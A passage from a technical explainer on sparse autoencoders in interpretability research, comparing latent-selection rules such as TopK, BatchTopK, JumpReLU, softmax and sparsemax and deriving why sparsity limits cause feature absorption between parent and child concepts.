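Under BatchTopK, latents on the same input hardly compete, even during training. Suppose the second latent stands for "starts with S" and the third for "short", and the third latent's score on input A rises from 0.5 to 1.7. Under TopK with k = 2, "short" now takes second place, and "starts with S" stops firing although its score is still 1.6. Under BatchTopK, the four highest scores in the batch are now 2.0, 1.7, 1.6 and 0.9, so the same latents fire as before.

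Real batches are much larger. Bussmann and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per batch, so with k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 activations. A latent that newly qualifies on one token displaces the weakest activation kept in the whole batch, which is almost certainly on another token. Under TopK, it would have to displace one of the 32 latents active on the same token.

In TopK, a specific latent can push a general one out on the same input. BatchTopK latents also compete for places during training, but the method is closer to a threshold rule, with a threshold that moves during training to keep the average number of active latents per input at k. If a BatchTopK latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, the more likely cause is competition in the loss, which JumpReLU also has.

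A TopK SAE can also run with a fixed threshold, which changes little on average. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that switching a TopK SAE to a threshold lowered its share of variance explained only from 0.8577 to 0.8511. A BatchTopK SAE did very slightly better with a threshold than with TopK selection. However, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes that a TopK SAE with a threshold matches the original's average L0 but not its selection of latents on each token. Whether a particular latent fires on a particular input can therefore depend on which rule the SAE was running.

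According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), no gradient adjusts BatchTopK's shared threshold, unlike JumpReLU's learned thresholds, so it may be too high for some latents and too low for others. The encoder can partly compensate by scaling a latent's scores up or down.

### What each rule can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules by treating each as a projection, which replaces the list of scores with the nearest list that meets a constraint. For ReLU, the constraint is that no entry is negative. TopK adds the constraint that at most k entries are nonzero. On input A with k = 2, the nearest permitted list is 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0, because setting the two smallest scores to zero changes the list least. JumpReLU is the sum of two projections, one of which is an on-off step.

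"Nearest" here refers to the scores, not the reconstruction. When directions overlap, the k highest-scoring latents can include two that contribute much the same thing and leave out a lower-scoring one that would have added something new.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) gives a related derivation that shows how JumpReLU and TopK differ. JumpReLU minimizes a loss that adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent and half the squared score for each dropped one. It therefore keeps a latent if its score exceeds √(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1, so input B's score of 0.9 is dropped, which adds 0.405 to the loss, whereas keeping it would add 0.5. TopK has no penalty per latent and instead limits how many can be active.

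Zhu and colleagues then allow negative values. Their AbsTopK rule keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. From the scores 2.0, 1.6, −1.8 and 0.2, TopK with k = 2 keeps 2.0 and 1.6, while AbsTopK keeps 2.0 and −1.8. This lets one latent represent two opposites. For example, one latent in their SAE was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". An ordinary SAE needs two latents for such a pair, or it misses one side. Bal found missing sides in a toy SAE that was otherwise very good. Two of its 22 features pointed almost exactly opposite to other features, and the latent along each shared line fired only for the positive side.

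Zhu and colleagues report that AbsTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK at most values of k in tests on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK had 30 to 40 percent lower error than TopK on artificial data, but higher error on activations from a language model and a vision model. Whether AbsTopK does better on real models is therefore unsettled and may depend on how the SAEs are trained.

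The rules also differ in the shape of a latent's receptive field, the set of inputs on which it fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

A TopK latent's receptive field is made up of wedges that meet at one point, which is the origin if the encoder has no bias. Without a bias, doubling an input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which latents fire depends only on the input's direction. TopK can therefore isolate a concept that occupies its own range of angles, even when no flat boundary could separate it from other concepts. It can't separate two concepts that lie in the same direction at different strengths. It also assigns the same number of latents to every concept, regardless of complexity.

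Hindupur and colleagues didn't analyse BatchTopK, but the shape of its receptive fields follows from its threshold. At inference, a BatchTopK latent fires when its score exceeds a fixed number, so its receptive field is a half-space, as with JumpReLU, rather than a wedge, as with TopK. The number of active latents can also vary between inputs.

To test the effect of shape, Hindupur and colleagues generated six two-dimensional clusters of points, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately near the origin and far from it. A straight line can separate any far cluster from the rest, but not a near one, because the near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones. As predicted, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a far cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1) but reached an F1 of at most about 0.5 on a near one.

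TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds, although it should have handled them because every cluster has its own range of angles. Hindupur and colleagues found that it reconstructed the data very accurately by using two latents as a pair of axes for all of it. This wasn't a fair test of sparse selection, because k was at least 4 and two axes are enough to describe any point in a plane. But it does show that training can fail to produce a useful receptive field that the selection rule permits.

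The second test, which gave a clearer result, used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions, so no single small k suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and did well on nearly all of them.

The same problem appeared in a small transformer that Hindupur and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar, where TopK needed different values of k for different parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU also reached their best F1 at a different L0 for each part of speech. A new design based on sparsemax did better in these tests. But all of the tests used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, so they don't show how well any of these rules handles parent and child concepts that are present together.

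## What changes when competition is soft, as in softmax and sparsemax?

TopK selects which latents fire but doesn't change their activities. Softmax and sparsemax instead divide a fixed total among the latents, so one latent's activity can rise only if others fall. This makes the competition more gradual, but it causes a problem for nested concepts, because when a parent and its child are both present, their latents have to share a total that either could have had alone.

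None of the papers that introduced SAEs with these rules reports a test for absorption among its main results, so conclusions about hierarchies are based mostly on arithmetic.

### Softmax and temperature

Softmax turns a list of scores s into shares p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly softmax favors higher scores. The ratio between two latents' shares is exp(gap/T), where gap is the difference between their scores. On input A, the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.6. The first latent gets 1.5 times the second one's share at T = 1 and about 55 times as much at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and softmax approaches winner-take-all, unless two latents tie for first place.

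| Rule | Input A: 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.2 | Input B: 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.42, 0.23, 0.19, 0.17 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sparsemax | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 |

The softmax figures are rounded, since softmax never gives exactly zero.

If the first latent's score on input A rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the second latent's share at T = 1 falls from 0.33 to 0.18. The third and fourth shares shrink by the same factor. Softmax inhibits all the other latents in equal proportion, whether or not their directions overlap with the winner's. Explaining away should be more selective and suppress only latents that could account for the same evidence.

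Softmax and sparsemax shares also don't reflect the overall strength of the scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. Under sparsemax, the first latent gets a share of 0.8 on input B and only 0.7 on input A, although its score on B is less than half its score on A. A latent's share can show how strongly a feature is present only if some other latent takes up the remainder.

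### Shares as responsibilities

Softmax has a natural statistical interpretation. A mixture model assumes that exactly one of several components produced each input, and a component's responsibility is the probability that it was the one. Suppose that the components are equally common, and that each is a round Gaussian cloud of points with centre μᵢ and the same variance σ² in every direction. The responsibilities are then a softmax with T = σ² and the scores

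sᵢ = μᵢ · a − ‖μᵢ‖²/2

An ordinary SAE encoder can compute these scores, with μᵢ as the latent's row of W and the second term as its bias. As the variance shrinks, softmax assigns each input entirely to its nearest centre, as k-means does. Softmax is therefore a soft version of the clustering that competitive learning performs.

A mixture model assumes that one component produced each input, which is reasonable if the concepts exclude one another, like noun and verb. But for the word "short", it has to divide the probability between a component for the word and a component for its first letter, even though both descriptions are completely true.

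### How sparsemax sets its threshold

Sparsemax finds the list of shares that is nearest to the scores, subject to the shares adding up to 1 and none being negative. It does this by subtracting a threshold τ from every score and setting negative results to zero. If m latents survive, the threshold is

τ = (sum of the m highest scores − 1) / m

To find m, add latents in order of score until the next one would fall at or below the threshold that its own inclusion implies. On input A:

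- With two latents, τ = (2.0 + 1.6 − 1)/2 = 1.3. The second score, 1.6, is above this, so the second latent survives.
- With three latents, τ = (2.0 + 1.6 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 1.03. The third score, 0.5, is below this, so the third latent does not survive.

The threshold is therefore 1.3, and the shares are 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 and 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3.

Sparsemax combines soft and hard competition. If the first score rises to 2.2, the second latent's share falls gradually, from 0.3 to 0.2. The share reaches zero when the first score reaches 2.6, because a latent that leads all others by at least 1 always receives the whole total. Dividing the scores by a lower temperature makes such leads more common. The number of latents with nonzero shares can vary between inputs, so the designer doesn't have to choose k.

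This arithmetic takes the scores as given, but training changes them too. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) studied language models in which a router picks two of 27 subnetworks, called experts, for each token. They trained several versions with about a billion parameters that differed only in how the router turns scores into shares. Sparsemax gives the second expert a share of zero when the first expert's score leads by at least 1, which happened for only 6.9 percent of tokens. Normmax, a related rule, has the same threshold but dropped the second expert for 21.3 percent of tokens.

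The difference must come from the scores the two routers learned. Scores in the sparsemax and normmax routers also varied less than half as much as those in the softmax router. These routers are not SAEs, but an SAE's encoder also learns its scores, so a rule that looks strict may produce little competition in practice.

### What a fixed total does to parent and child

The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let the parent's direction u and the child's direction v be orthogonal unit vectors. An ordinary S word has the activation vector u, and "short" has u + v. The latents' activities must sum to 1, and the SAE has no offset. A latent's atom is its decoder column.

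With the atoms u and v, the SAE can reconstruct u exactly but not u + v. Its best approximation of u + v gives each atom a weight of 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. A combined atom of length 1 that points along u + v reduces the error to 0.17. Atoms of length 1 can't remove the error completely, because a weighted average of them is never longer than 1, and u + v has length 1.41. If atoms can be longer than 1, a combined atom removes the error.

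| Atoms available | Error on u | Error on u + v | Is the parent's latent active on "short"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0 | 0.5 | yes, at 0.5 |
| u, v and (u + v)/1.41 | 0 | 0.17 | no |
| u and u + v | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2u, 2v and a zero atom | 0 | 0 | yes, at 0.5 |

The second and third rows are cases of absorption.

The last row avoids it. Hindupur and colleagues prove that any ordinary sparse code can be rewritten with a fixed total. They shrink the data until no input needs activities that add up to more than 1, then add an atom of zeros whose activity brings the total to 1. Making the atoms longer has the same effect as shrinking the data. In this example, u is half of 2u plus half of the zero atom, and u + v is half of 2u plus half of 2v. The parent's latent has an activity of 0.5 both times, so it has no gap.

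A fixed total therefore doesn't make absorption unavoidable. It favours combined atoms when all atoms have length 1, but not when the dictionary can use longer atoms and a zero atom. The solution in the last row uses two active latents on each input, though, so any pressure to use fewer would still favour the combined atom.

### SAEs that use sparsemax

The sparsemax design that Hindupur and colleagues tested is called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score depends on how close the input is:

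sᵢ = −‖a − wᵢ‖² / T

SpaDE learns T during training and applies sparsemax to the scores. Using distance lets a latent respond to one region of the space, which a JumpReLU latent can't do. In a test with six clusters, SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both near and far clusters. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, the number of active latents almost exactly matched each cluster's number of dimensions at one setting.

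SpaDE also divided one of the six clusters into two groups. Hindupur and colleagues warn that if the sparsity is too aggressive, SpaDE's latents may capture special cases instead of general concepts. Because the concepts in their tests were mutually exclusive, the tests could show a concept splitting but not a parent concept's latent failing to activate when a child concept is present.

There is some reason to expect that it would, because SpaDE's training loss includes a penalty that pulls prototypes towards the inputs on which they are active. The penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the squared distance between its prototype and the input, then sums over latents. In the example above, prototypes at u and u + v would make the penalty zero on both inputs, while prototypes at 2u, 2v and 0 would give a penalty of 1 on u and 2 on u + v.

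Those three prototypes would also give the wrong activities, because the point u + v is equally far from all of them. Each latent would get a third of the total, and the reconstruction would be a third too short. Training could correct this, because SpaDE's prototypes don't have to coincide with its atoms. But a parent's latent that is active on both inputs will always incur some penalty, since its prototype can't match both. This is also a derivation, but it would be easy to test.

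*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Sparsemax SAE, which borrows the attention mechanism of language models. It scores the input against a set of learned concept vectors, turns the scores into weights with sparsemax, and takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of the same vectors, so the encoder and decoder share their concept vectors. The atoms can have any length, so the limit on unit-length atoms does not apply.

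On activations from GPT-2 Small, it had a lower normalised reconstruction error than TopK and BatchTopK at every dictionary size:

| Latents | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax SAE | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

These figures are weak evidence that sparsemax selects better latents. Wang and colleagues don't report the L0 of their own SAE on GPT-2, so it may have used more latents. Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 latents also made the reconstruction several times worse for all three designs. A larger dictionary should not do that, so something besides the selection rule probably affected the results.

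An experiment with images gives better evidence for sparsemax itself. Wang and colleagues reconstructed an image model's activations using only the latent that fired most often for each class, then measured how accurately the model classified the images. Replacing ReLU with sparsemax in an otherwise ordinary SAE raised accuracy from 3.1 to 7.9 percent, and adding the attention design raised it to 10.9 percent. These accuracies are far below the model's normal 67 percent, but the increases suggest that single latents carried more of the information that identifies a class.

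Wang and colleagues mention absorption only as a possible explanation for some unclear latents. One such latent, which fired on a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi, grouped short sleeves with similar patterns of colour. This looks more like two concepts merging than like a general latent with gaps, but they did not measure either one.

### Learning from responsibilities alone

The mixture-model interpretation can also produce a design without a decoder. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trained a single layer whose units output distances d, with zero as the best possible match. The main part of the loss is

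−log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

which is low when at least one unit is close to the input. The gradient of this loss with respect to a unit's distance is exactly that unit's responsibility. Gradient descent therefore resembles expectation maximisation, the standard method for fitting mixture models. That method alternates between computing responsibilities and moving each component towards the inputs for which it is responsible.

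Training on images of handwritten digits with this loss alone left all 64 units dead, meaning their outputs hardly varied between inputs. Adding a penalty on low variance kept every unit alive but left many of them nearly identical. Adding a further penalty on correlated outputs reduced a measure of this redundancy from 1,875 to 29.

The resulting units looked like whole digits, with several variants of each, such as vertical and slanted 1s. A linear classifier trained on their outputs reached 93.4 percent accuracy, compared with 90.3 percent for a simple SAE and about 92 percent for the raw pixels. Oursland attributes the whole-digit shapes to soft competition, since a component of a mixture model has to account for an entire input. Units become prototypes in competitive learning for the same reason.

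But the competition in this model seems to have been very mild. The entropy of the responsibilities was 3.85, the same as for an even split among 47 of the 64 units. An average of about 47 units also had an output of zero, the best possible match, so most units apparently matched each input equally well. When Oursland removed the main loss and kept the two penalties, no units died, redundancy stayed at 28, and the responsibilities became more concentrated, so the penalties account for much of the model's behavior. Digits also exclude one another, so this experiment provides little evidence about parent and child concepts.

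### Softmax inside the language model

Before SAEs became common, researchers at Anthropic tried to make a language model's own neurons easier to interpret through soft competition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's score by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A value concentrated in one neuron stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). This should encourage the model to represent each feature with one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

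In blinded tests, the change raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35 to 60 percent, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But it also made models perform like ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size.

Unfortunately, the LayerNorm also undid part of the competition. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it and the LayerNorm can enlarge it again. In fact, the softmax denominator, through which the neurons compete, cancels out entirely:

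LayerNorm(x × softmax(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features had survived as small activations that later layers could still use. They still considered SoLU a net improvement because people could understand more neurons. This suggests that soft competition in SAEs can make a feature hard to see without removing its influence.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, by Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), a router selects 38 of 768 small experts, weights them by softmax, and lets each write only to its own entry of the layer's output. Descriptions of these entries were more specific than in an ordinary model, scoring 0.523 against 0.375. This design prevents two experts from writing to the same entry, but it doesn't ensure that a general concept gets an entry of its own.

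### Routing between groups of latents

Softmax can also be used to choose between whole groups of latents. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a large SAE into smaller TopK SAEs, again called experts. A router gives each expert a softmax share, sends the input only to the expert with the largest share, and multiplies that expert's reconstruction by its share so that the router can be trained. Competition between experts is therefore winner-take-all despite the softmax, and the latents inside the chosen expert then compete under TopK.

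A Switch SAE is designed to save computation by computing scores for only one expert. With the same amount of computation, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than a TopK SAE, but with the same total number of latents, it did worse.

Mudide and colleagues suspected that experts were learning duplicate features. An input can use only one group of features, and no division into groups is perfect, since features from different groups will sometimes occur together. They counted latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. TopK SAEs had almost none, but in Switch SAEs the share was 5 to 10 percent, or roughly 1,200 to 2,500 latents in a dictionary of 24,576. The share was smaller at higher L0.

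General features should be especially prone to duplication, although Mudide and colleagues did not test this. If "short" goes to one expert and "sharp" to another, each expert needs its own latent for "starts with S". No single latent then covers the whole concept, even if each one works perfectly within its expert. The training loss makes this more likely for common concepts, because it pushes the router to use all experts equally often.

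One natural remedy is to activate at least two experts per input and make all their latents compete in a single TopK selection, as Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Redundancy*. They also amplified the differences between encoder rows within each expert. They report 24 percent lower reconstruction error and 99 percent less redundancy than earlier expert-routed SAEs. Most of the gain in reconstruction came from activating two experts instead of one, probably because a general latent in one expert can then fire together with a specific latent in another.

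However, a low duplicate count doesn't show that general latents are intact. Suppose one expert has a latent for "short" with the direction u + v₁, and another has a latent for "sharp" with the direction u + v₂. Both contain the whole "starts with S" direction u, but if u, v₁ and v₂ have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, their sums have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Xu and colleagues also used a cut-off of 0.9, so these latents would count as distinct even if both had absorbed the same parent.

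## Why does a limit on active latents produce absorption?

Absorption need not reduce reconstruction accuracy. A child feature occurs only when its parent does, so a child's latent that includes the parent's direction adds that direction only where it belongs. The parent's own latent can then stay inactive, but how much this helps depends on the sparsity rule. An L1 penalty adds to the loss for all latent activity on every input, while under TopK an extra active latent is a disadvantage only when all k places are needed.

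### The proof for an L1 penalty

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss of an SAE with ReLU latents and an L1 penalty. As before, u and v are the parent's and child's directions, so an ordinary S word is u and "short" is u + v. The proof varies one number, δ, from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | u − δv | u |
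| Child's | v | v + δu |

As δ rises, the child's decoder column includes more of the parent's direction. The parent's encoder row also gets a larger negative weight on the child's direction, which lowers the parent latent's score whenever the child is present.

On an ordinary S word, the parent's latent scores 1 and the child's scores 0, so the reconstruction is u. On "short", the parent's latent scores 1 − δ and the child's scores 1:

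(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer the clean latents. The L1 penalty gives it a reason to prefer the others. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and the parent is present alone with probability p₁₀, the average total activity of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent's latent does not activate on any input that contains the child.

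In the proof, the child's decoder column can grow from length 1 to 1.41, but many SAEs fix the length of every column at 1. In those SAEs, the child's latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, so absorption still lowers the total activity on "short", but only from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1.

A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, also produces absorption, but less smoothly. A little absorption doesn't reduce the penalty, because both latents still fire on "short". The penalty drops in a single step when the parent latent's score of 1 − δ falls below its threshold.

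### What happens in toy models

The proof compares solutions along one path and doesn't show that training will follow it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Their main toy model has four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAE has four latents. One feature is present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each.

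When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature (the child) occur only when the first (the parent) did. They changed nothing else, including the features' frequencies, so the child still occurred in 5 percent of inputs. The parent's latent now fired only when the child was absent, and the child's decoder column contained both features' directions. The two unrelated latents stayed clean.

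The L1 coefficient was 0.00003. By the formula for columns of length 1, full absorption lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.27, which reduces the loss by about 0.000001. Even this small reduction could be enough to produce absorption, because nothing opposed it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same gap in a toy model with a tree of features, then tests nested dictionaries as a remedy.

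In a real model, a feature's strength varies between inputs. Chanin and colleagues imitated this by letting the parent's strength vary around 1 with a spread of 0.1. This produced partial absorption, in which the parent's latent usually still fires when the child is present, but only weakly.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
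| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers match the proof's formulas when δ is about 0.78. The parent latent's activity is the parent's strength minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative, and √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27.

δ stays below 1 because a latent can't have negative activity. The child's latent now supplies a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. The parent's latent can't subtract any excess, so the fixed amount has to be low enough that the parent's strength rarely falls below it.

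Partial absorption is easy to overlook. In the second row of the table, the parent is at full strength but its latent fires at less than a quarter of its usual level, so anyone who ignores weak activity would miss it. Chanin and colleagues' own measure of absorption in language models also excludes these cases, because it counts only latents that are completely inactive.

Absorption doesn't require perfect nesting either. In another toy model, the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. This time absorption caused an error in the reconstruction. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95, which by the same formulas means that the reconstruction included about 0.3 of the absent parent.

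### Why clean latents are unstable

Another approach is to work out what properties the best possible dictionary must have. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) did this for the L1 penalty, assuming that the encoder can produce whatever activities are best, and derived a condition that every pair of latents must meet, even in a solution that is only locally optimal.

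The condition is that −s lies within the range of values the first latent takes while the second is inactive, where s is the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. The first latent's values are scaled so that −1 means inactive and 0 is its average activity.

Clean latents for a parent and child fail this test. Whenever the parent's latent is inactive, the child's is inactive too, so the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires s = 1, meaning both latents have the same direction. With absorption, the child's latent is active while the parent's is inactive, so the range runs from −1 to well above 0 and the condition is easy to meet.

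Dorrell also checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations on the SAE's training dataset, though some appeared on other data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for "as" or "like" did, which made the two a nested pair. These results fit the theory, but the test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the narrower latent fires strongly without the broader one on a single token.

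Dorrell's condition assumes an L1 penalty. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) also cover TopK and BatchTopK in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they prove a weaker result. They show that if an encoder can make one latent fire for all dog breeds, then some encoder can also make that latent skip one breed, such as border collies, while another latent fires for that breed. They connect such patterns to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss.

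This helps explain why training might get stuck in absorption, but not why it would reach it in the first place. Tang and colleagues use an approximate loss that considers each feature separately, but absorption uses one fewer active latent only when features occur together.

### When TopK runs out of places

TopK has no penalty, so the L1 proof doesn't apply to it. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose that all features have strength 1 and are at right angles, and let x be the direction of an unrelated feature. With k = 2, the squared errors are:

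| Features present | Clean latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and unrelated feature | 0 | 0 |
| Parent, child and unrelated feature | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, three clean latents would need to be active, but only two can be, so the reconstruction is missing one feature. With absorption, the child's latent supplies both u and v, so the other active latent can represent the unrelated feature.

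More generally, suppose that m features are present, including the child and its parent. If m is greater than k, clean latents leave an error of m − k, and absorption reduces it by 1. If m is k or less, the latents for all m features can be active, so absorption doesn't reduce the error. Absorption also requires the child's latent to be among the k selected. With decoder columns of length 1, it is selected because it scores 1.41 and the others score 1.

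Even a small amount of absorption reduces the error on the crowded input, which is (1 − δ)² and falls fastest near δ = 0. When the parent's latent loses its place, the residual is u, and the gradient moves the decoder column of every active latent towards u, including the child's and the unrelated latent's. On inputs where the unrelated feature occurs without the parent, the error pushes its column back. No input pushes the child's column back in this way, because the child never occurs without the parent.

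If the limit leaves room for another latent, however, the parent's latent could also fire and add u a second time. The SAE can prevent this with the same negative encoder weight as in the L1 proof.

The closest published support comes from *Sparse but Wrong*, which used a toy model with 50 correlated features, 11 of them present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 5 learned latents that mixed features and had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE whose latents were the true features had a higher error, 4.88, at the same L0, so minimizing reconstruction error alone favored the mixed latents.

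*Sparse but Wrong* also proves a version of this for two features that sometimes occur together and an SAE that can fire only one latent. The dictionary with the lowest error mixes the features, and the correct dictionary is not a local minimum. The features were correlated rather than nested, so the results support the general mechanism more than absorption in particular. If anything, nesting should favor mixing more, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. When two features are merely correlated, a mixed latent is wrong whenever the feature it fires for occurs alone.

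Having too few latents has a different effect from limiting how many can be active. *Feature Hedging* (2025) considers an SAE with a single latent for both parent and child, and finds that the latent's best direction lies between u and u + v, with or without a sparsity penalty.

### When inputs share their places

Under BatchTopK, a place that absorption frees on one input can be used on another input. Suppose one input contains only the parent and child, while another contains five features. Under TopK with k = 3, absorption on the first input doesn't help, because that input already has a spare place. Under BatchTopK with the same k, the two inputs share six places but contain seven features, so absorption on the first input frees a place for the feature that would otherwise be missing from the second.

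Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE without any L1 penalty. Their toy model had 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present in 40 percent of inputs, the child in 60 percent of those, and each of ten unrelated features in 15 percent of inputs, for an average of 2.14 features per input. With full absorption, a single latent covers the parent and child when both are present, so the average number of latents needed falls to 1.9. The SAE had k = 2, which allows an average of two active latents per input. That is enough for the absorbed solution but slightly too few for a separate latent for every feature present.

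To show what would happen with a larger k, the table gives the average reduction in squared error from full absorption for the same 12 features. These figures also come from a derivation.

| k | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0 |

BatchTopK stops rewarding absorption once k reaches the average number of features present, because the batch then has enough active latents to represent them all. TopK continues to reward it, because some inputs contain more than k features even when the average input doesn't. All else being equal, TopK should therefore cause more absorption than BatchTopK once k reaches that average. When k is very small, the two should cause about the same amount.

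This comparison covers only two dictionaries, one clean and one fully absorbed, and training could find others. It also assumes that every feature has the same strength. In a language model, a freed place would go to the strongest activation that had just missed the cutoff, and would reduce the reconstruction error by roughly the square of that activation's strength. Nobody knows how many features a typical token has, so nobody knows how large k needs to be. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If so, both rules would favor absorption in practice.

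### When only one latent can fire

With k = 1, a parent's latent and its child's can never fire together, whatever the SAE has learned. The selection rule itself does the excluding, so the encoder doesn't need a negative weight. This can be shown with two latents whose encoder rows are identical to their decoder columns, u for the parent and (u + v)/1.41 for the child:

| Input | Parent latent's score | Child latent's score | Reconstruction |
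|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.71 | u |
| u + v | 1 | 1.41 | u + v |

Both reconstructions are exact. The parent's latent has the same score on "short" as on any other S word, and is inactive there only because the child's latent scores higher.

The same latents would not work with k = 2. On an input with only the parent and child, both latents would fire, and the reconstruction would be 2u + v, with a squared error of 1. On the parent alone, the child's latent would also fire and add a squared error of 0.5. If an SAE absorbs when k leaves room for both latents, its encoder therefore has to learn to keep them from firing together.

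This difference affects how someone might find or repair the gap. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption through mismatches between the encoder and decoder, such as a negative weight in the parent's encoder row that its decoder column lacks. With k = 1 there may be no such mismatch, but the missing information is easier to recover because the parent latent's score is still 1 before selection. Under the L1 solution with δ = 1, the score itself is 0 on "short", so looking at scores instead of activities wouldn't help.

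### Tying the encoder to the decoder

If absorption depends on a mismatch between encoder and decoder, one remedy is to force them to be the same, which is called tying the SAE. *Broken Latents* reports that tying removed absorption in the four-feature toy model, and that the SAE learned every feature correctly.

The L1 proof suggests why tying an SAE's weights can prevent absorption when the L1 penalty is tiny. In a tied SAE, a negative weight on v in the parent's encoder row also appears in its decoder column, so the latent wrongly subtracts some of v on every ordinary S word. With columns of length 1, this adds an error of δ²/(1 + δ²), or 0.5 at full absorption, which is more than absorption saves in L1 penalty. But the k = 1 example had full absorption even with tied latents, so tying doesn't prevent absorption when only one latent can fire.

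Tying was less successful on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, where tied JumpReLU SAEs still had problems that looked like absorption. *Broken Latents* tested whether a shortage of latents could be the reason, with a five-latent tied SAE on a toy model with 20 features. The SAE had no latent for the parent, so the latents for its two children each took on part of the parent's direction. Each also took on a negative component of the other child's direction, probably so that the parent wouldn't be counted twice when both children were present.

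This is closer to hedging than to absorption, because there was no parent latent to develop a gap. When the SAE had more latents than there were features, tying still worked. A language model may well have more features than an SAE has latents, so this is a plausible explanation for the result on Gemma, but the toy model can't confirm it. An extra penalty on weak activations fixed most of the toy cases but has not worked well on language models so far.

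### When the parent replaces its children

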